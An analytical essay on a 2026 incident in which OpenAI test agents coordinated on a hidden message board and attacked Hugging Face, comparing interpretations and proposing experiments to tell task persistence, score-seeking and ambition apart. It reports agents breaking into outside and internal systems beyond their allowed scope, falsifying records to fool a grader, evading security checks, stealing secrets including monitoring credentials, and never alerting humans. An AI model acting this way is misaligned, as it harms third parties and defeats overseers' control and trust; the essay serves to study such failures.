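Early reports assumed that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) later reported that thousands had collaborated on the message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, roughly 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The 1,200 sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators traced well over 95% of a sample of messages to agents in their data, so the true number on the board is unlikely to be in the thousands.

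An "agent" here is one run of a model, with its own task and record. The 700 agents involved were runs of only two models. About 95% used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

### Civilisations and self-sacrifice

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the incident as the rise and fall of agent "civilizations". Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, shares the neuroscientist Anil Seth's complaint that phrases such as "giddy with excitement" make the agents sound too human, and would prefer an account written like an air-crash report. Patel had some basis for describing excitement, since one agent that found the board wrote "OH MY GOD!", but a model trained on human writing could produce those words whatever was going on inside it.

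The word "civilisation" is more useful than the excitement, because it draws attention to things no single agent planned. Within five days the agents had developed ways to label messages, keep mailboxes, reserve shared equipment and veto each other's plans. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

If this was a civilisation, its customs should outlive its members, and to some extent they did. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the signatures. However, OpenAI had wiped an earlier board on 6 July, and agents built a new one two days later without any messages to learn from. The research model had been trained while agents were using such boards, so the habit probably survived in the model. If so, similar boards should appear wherever agents trained this way share a service, even if no agent is there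 to pass on a tradition. A civilisation should also find something to do after its members' tasks are gone, and there is no sign that these agents did.

In *Import AI 471*, Jack Clark, who co-founded OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, was more worried about selflessness. He thinks agents that sacrifice themselves for a group make a frightening opponent, and that AI systems may already coordinate better than people. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, who felt the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which gives her personal view in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the incident a major warning shot.

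Some agents volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, because the others could learn from the result. Many of these volunteers were running out of time, though, or believed they had already failed because their records showed them looking at the secret code. One that still had plenty of time reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Another agent had thought of one of these experiments but called off its own attempt because the risk was too great. It seems to have expected to pass its own task.

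Clark's description implies that agents would give up a good chance of passing to help the group. The agent that called off its experiment is evidence against this, although it is only one case. But self-interest doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior either, because they regularly gave away discoveries without getting anything in return. OpenAI rewards its models in training for working with other agents through an official tool, and thinks this habit spread to unofficial channels. If so, the models should help other agents with honest work just as readily as with cheating.

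Their coordination was also uneven. Agents ignored each other's requests to hold off, and one announced a risky plan, allowed about forty seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody replied.

### Only optimising

In a column for Mint, the Indian lawyer Rahul Matthan replied to Patel that the agents were "neither ambitious nor selflessly loyal to the collective". He argued that they were simply using their allowance of computation to reach the goal they had been given by the shortest path. This explains why they showed so little concern for Hugging Face, since the marking did not reward it. If he is right, agents will do whatever gets them a pass with the least computation and ignore everything else.

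The agents did not take the shortest path. Handing in the codes would have been enough, but they spent days working around an obstacle that didn't exist. Matthan can answer that they were optimising according to what they believed about the marking. That is a good answer, but it explains their behaviour by a goal and a false belief, which is Dennett's intentional stance. Someone who knew only how OpenAI actually marked the tasks would have expected the agents to stop on the first night.

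Many of the agents noted that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, contrary to Matthan's claim that they didn't even pause before doing something that anyone with a conscience would have balked at. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that had asked for permission obeyed. But such scruples rarely changed what an agent did. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records and found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did so.

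### One program and careless people

Jerry Kaplan told Mounk that it was ridiculous to say the agents had collaborated or broken out. In his view, OpenAI ran many copies of one program in parallel to save time, and its test environment failed completely. He accuses the company of incompetence and negligence, and of trying to divert attention from both.

Kaplan's point about one program helps explain why the agents cooperated so easily. Nearly all of them had learned the same habits, so a message that made sense to one was likely to make sense to the others. But copies of one program can still collaborate, as the division of work on the board shows. They can also behave differently when they have processed different text, which is why one copy could ask permission to send an email and another could refuse.

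OpenAI unintentionally tested whether repairing the environment would solve the problem. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service they were using for messages. Over the next two days the company blocked the flaw they had exploited and switched to a clean copy of the service. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another flaw. A properly isolated environment might have held them, but the repair didn't stop them searching for a way out, and Kaplan's description doesn't explain why they searched so hard.

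The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published a similar argument, *Rogue AI didn't breach Hugging Face, human decisions did*. As Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026) summarises it, OpenAI's engineers disabled the safeguards, recognised that a model was exploiting a weakness and chose not to intervene.

OpenAI's report partly confirms this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents using the internal service as a message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. But that was two weeks before the break-in, and the report doesn't describe anyone watching the attack on Hugging Face and letting it continue. The company mostly missed or misjudged warnings. Earlier ones came in May, when agents took over two Hugging Face users' accounts and apparently probed the site for weaknesses, according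 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. An outside researcher pieced this together months later.

The Bulletin's explanation implies that the same models will behave much better under better management. OpenAI has some evidence for this. When it gave a model the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, the model's tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym tasks could fall more than a hundredfold. The company calls these experiments preliminary, and it has a stake in the result.

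In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that the official inquiries into the incident, which include those of a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, could end up building OpenAI's defence for it if they concentrate on the models' behaviour. That is a good reason to examine what managers knew, but the managers' decisions explain only why the agents were able to attack Hugging Face, not why they did. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* grants that in some sense the AI only did what OpenAI told it to, and still describes it as a misaligned AI going rogue. Both descriptions can be true, and OpenAI can be at fault for making the attack possible and still need to find out why the agents carried it out.

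### The incidents at Anthropic

Like OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four such incidents, all of which happened during cybersecurity tests. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

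Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment. The models had been asked to hack something and told it wasn't real, so their main failure was being too slow to doubt what they had been told. OpenAI's agents had less of an excuse, because their instructions restricted them to one weakness in one program and many wrote that Hugging Face was off limits.

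The agents also tried to hide what they had done. At least a fifth of those in the investigators' data were interested in altering the records of their own work, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of them. In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents always aimed to deceive the marking program that they wrongly believed existed. Agents also worked around automatic security checks, and a few gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files, but they hardly ever reasoned about hiding from people. Most of the deception was more like a pupil forging the working in a maths exam than a conspiracy against humanity.

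Four cases without concealment don't show that Claude models never conceal anything. If half of all such incidents involved concealment, there would be a one in sixteen chance of finding none in four cases. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, and its four cases don't include a separate incident that British government testers reported.

### Lessons from a chimpanzee

In the 1960s and 1970s several groups of psychologists tried to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe, seeing a swan, signed "water" and then "bird", and people said she had invented a new word. She might equally have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace of Columbia University had teachers raise another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who produced thousands of combinations of signs. Terrace believed that Nim was making sentences until he studied the videotapes and saw that the teachers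 had often made the same signs just before Nim did. He published this finding in 1979.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compare that research with work on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues aims its makers don't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they argue that researchers in both fields expected to find human-like minds, relied too much on striking anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for. Some experimenters, for instance, told a model to achieve a goal at all costs and were then alarmed when it did as instructed. Others published a memorable piece of a model's reasoning without saying how often similar reasoning occurred, or what the model did in a comparable situation where it had no reason to scheme. Summerfield and colleagues don't rule out scheming, but they want researchers to state their hypotheses,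 use control conditions and take more care with words such as "wants" and "pretends".

The Hugging Face investigation is open to some of the same criticism, as the investigators realise. Unlike Terrace, who could watch the tapes himself, they had far too much material to read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol search it and pick out interesting passages. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. It was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it was misleading them.

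There are several replies to Summerfield and colleagues, though none settles what the agents were aiming at. Nobody was coaxing OpenAI's agents to build a message board or attack another company, whereas Nim's teachers wanted him to sign. Researchers disputed whether the apes' signs meant anything, but an intruder was running code on Hugging Face's servers whatever the agents' messages meant. And a single well-documented case proves that something can happen, which is often what a safety engineer needs to know.

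The best reply is to do controlled experiments. Ape researchers eventually did them with a bonobo called Kanzi, who responded correctly to 72% of 660 unusual spoken requests, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. This was much better evidence of understanding than the story of the swan, though it didn't show that apes have human language. AI researchers have started doing similar experiments. For instance, they made a grader more visible to Hacker Opus to see whether it would then do things it had refused to do.

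In OpenAI's figures, unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. This suggests that agents turned to the board because they were stuck, and that the models had no general urge to conspire. But an agent stops working once it solves its task, so it has less time to find the board. Some of the difference may therefore be due to time, since OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join.

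### Three hypotheses

The rival descriptions leave at least three possibilities for what an agent like this is aiming at:

- **Task persistence.** It keeps trying to do what someone asked, including by routes that nobody allowed.
- **Score-seeking.** It has learned to aim at whatever it expects a marker to reward, on any task.
- **Independent ambition.** It works towards something that no task calls for, such as gaining power or staying in operation.

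All three would count as wants under Gowers's definition, so showing that the agents had wants doesn't help to choose between them.

The events of May fit task persistence well. One agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from files it couldn't reach, and attacked an internal service to try to get them. Another needed a protein database for its task, as an honest worker might, and left a note asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. During training, a third agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, which the site didn't allow, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. OpenAI had aimed for this kind of persistence, and according to CyberScoop it describes the research model as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work".

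Task persistence is a less convincing explanation of what happened in July. The agents were supposed to use a particular weakness, but many concluded that this was impossible and put their effort into making it look as if they had done it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". They acted roughly as an agent would if it cared about its score, since an agent that cared about the task would have reported that it couldn't be done.

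Training could easily have led agents to seek high scores. OpenAI found that one agent, told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, had obtained the original and copied it. The agent received the full reward, which made such behaviour more likely. Cheating and probing of forbidden systems both became more common over the training runs OpenAI reviewed.

The evidence for independent ambition is weaker. The investigators had Sol label the motives that 100 agents expressed as they joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 expressed interest in the marking program, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The agent that did most to organise the cheating, known as PHASEONE[big], hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to its own task, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection.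 An agent seeking power would be unlikely to abandon a company's servers because they didn't help with its task. Some agents also ended their own runs to give the others information, which is hard to reconcile with a general drive to survive.

However, 66 of the 100 were interested in shared equipment or login details more broadly. One would expect this if access had become an instrumental goal, useful for getting good marks on many different tasks. A diagnosis of score-seeking is therefore not reassuring, because an agent that only wants good marks may still gain a great deal of power while pursuing them.

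The record is also incomplete for the events most relevant to ambition. Agents went on to break into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including login details for one of its security monitoring tools. An agent trying to escape human control would value those login details, but so would one collecting every password it could find. Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' reasoning only up to 13 July, before most of this happened.

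### How to tell them apart

Researchers could tell the hypotheses apart by changing the circumstances while an agent is working, in a test environment that really is sealed. They could let the agent gain some access it isn't supposed to have, then make one of the changes below.

| Change | Task persistence | Score-seeking | Independent ambition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task becomes solvable | Goes back and solves it | Takes whichever route looks surest to pass | Solves it but keeps the access |
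| A new task replaces the old one | Drops the old project | Finds out how the new task is marked | Continues the old project under cover of the new task |
| Nobody will mark the work | Tries just as hard | Tries less and stops faking results | Carries on |
| Keeping the access costs marks | Keeps it only if the task needs it | Gives it up | Keeps it and accepts the lower mark |

Whether an agent sacrifices anything matters most when judging ambition, because an agent that loses nothing by keeping a password may keep it out of habit. Suppose an agent can earn 100 points by handing back its access and 90 by keeping it, and the access is of no further use for the task. Handing it back is weak evidence against ambition, since a patient schemer might do the same. But if the agent repeatedly gives up ten points to keep access on unrelated tasks, neither diligence nor a desire for points explains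 it.

Some results would be ambiguous. A model that doesn't believe the researchers when they say nobody is marking its work may keep behaving as if somebody were. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to fool a marker that didn't exist, so this is a real possibility. Researchers could check for it by varying both whether the claim is true and how believable it is. Different hypotheses could also be true of different agents, or of the same agent at different times. An agent might start by looking for a missing file and learn to care about marks only because looking for files kept earning them.

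The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has a list of 44 incidents in which leading AI companies' agents escaped from tests, falsified their results or did things their users hadn't wanted. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. Wijk and colleagues had the messages and written reasoning of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but they couldn't run it on new tasks or study its training data. OpenAI told them that the model wasn't available to its own researchers either.
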